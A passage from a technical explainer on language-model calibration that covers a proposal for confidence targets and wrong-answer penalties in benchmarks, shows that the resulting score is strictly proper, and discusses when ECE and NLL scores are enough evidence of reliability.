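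Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the test must state the target openly. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does will each score best under some penalty, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. They also propose adding targets to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

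The desired behaviour, called "behavioral calibration", is for the model to answer when its chance of being right is above the target and otherwise abstain. Evaluators can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a probability or adding up the probabilities of different wordings of an answer.

The proposal is closer to NLL than to ECE. Suppose a test uses every target between 0 and 1 equally often, and the model answers whenever its confidence $c$ is above the target. Averaging over the targets gives a score of

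$$c \ \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad c + \ln(1 - c) \ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$, which is highest at $c = p$. The score is therefore strictly proper, and it penalizes confident errors logarithmically, as NLL does. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, even if it is well calibrated, will score worse than one whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

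Like NLL, the proposal is also sensitive to grading errors. With a target of 90%, marking a valid answer wrong lowers the score for that answer by 10 points. If graders do that for 2% of answers, a model that is always right averages 0.80 instead of 1. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer may fail to match the reference text only because the list omits a valid wording. It also notes that wrong answers are not always guesses. A model that has learned a common misconception may give it high confidence, and no penalty will make the model abstain unless its confidence changes too.

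A model that abstains more often does not necessarily abstain at the stated target, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) takes its title from this distinction. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models are behaviorally calibrated. They also acknowledge that three outcomes are a simplification, since people express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

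### Uses for which the scores are enough

A low ECE on a large test set shows that the model's confidence was close to its accuracy on average, for inputs like those and with that prompt and those answer options. If one model has a lower NLL than another on the same questions, it typically gave the right answers more probability. Some zero-shot uses require little more evidence than this.

One such use is estimating totals. A library that tags 100,000 photographs may only want to know roughly how many tags are wrong. If the mean confidence is 85% and ECE on similar photographs is at most 0.02, between 13,000 and 17,000 tags are wrong. Calibration errors that cancel between subgroups don't matter here, because the library needs only the total.

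A user who can label a sample of real inputs can also use it to choose between models. The model with the lower NLL on that sample is the better default when the user doesn't know how serious each kind of error would be.

The scores can also support routine tasks such as sorting a shop's own product photographs. The list of classes is complete, the photographs keep coming from the same source, the software uses the same probabilities that the shop tested, and staff can easily correct doubtful cases. All four premises are therefore plausible, and a wrong label does little harm.

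A benchmark score is much weaker evidence of reliability when a model reads scans for individual patients, filters posts from people who try to evade it, or answers questions in fluent text with no sign of doubt. These uses need labelled cases from the actual setting, including rare groups and inputs that fit none of the options. A few hundred cases are enough to find large errors. The use is still zero-shot as long as the labels serve only to check the model, not to train it.
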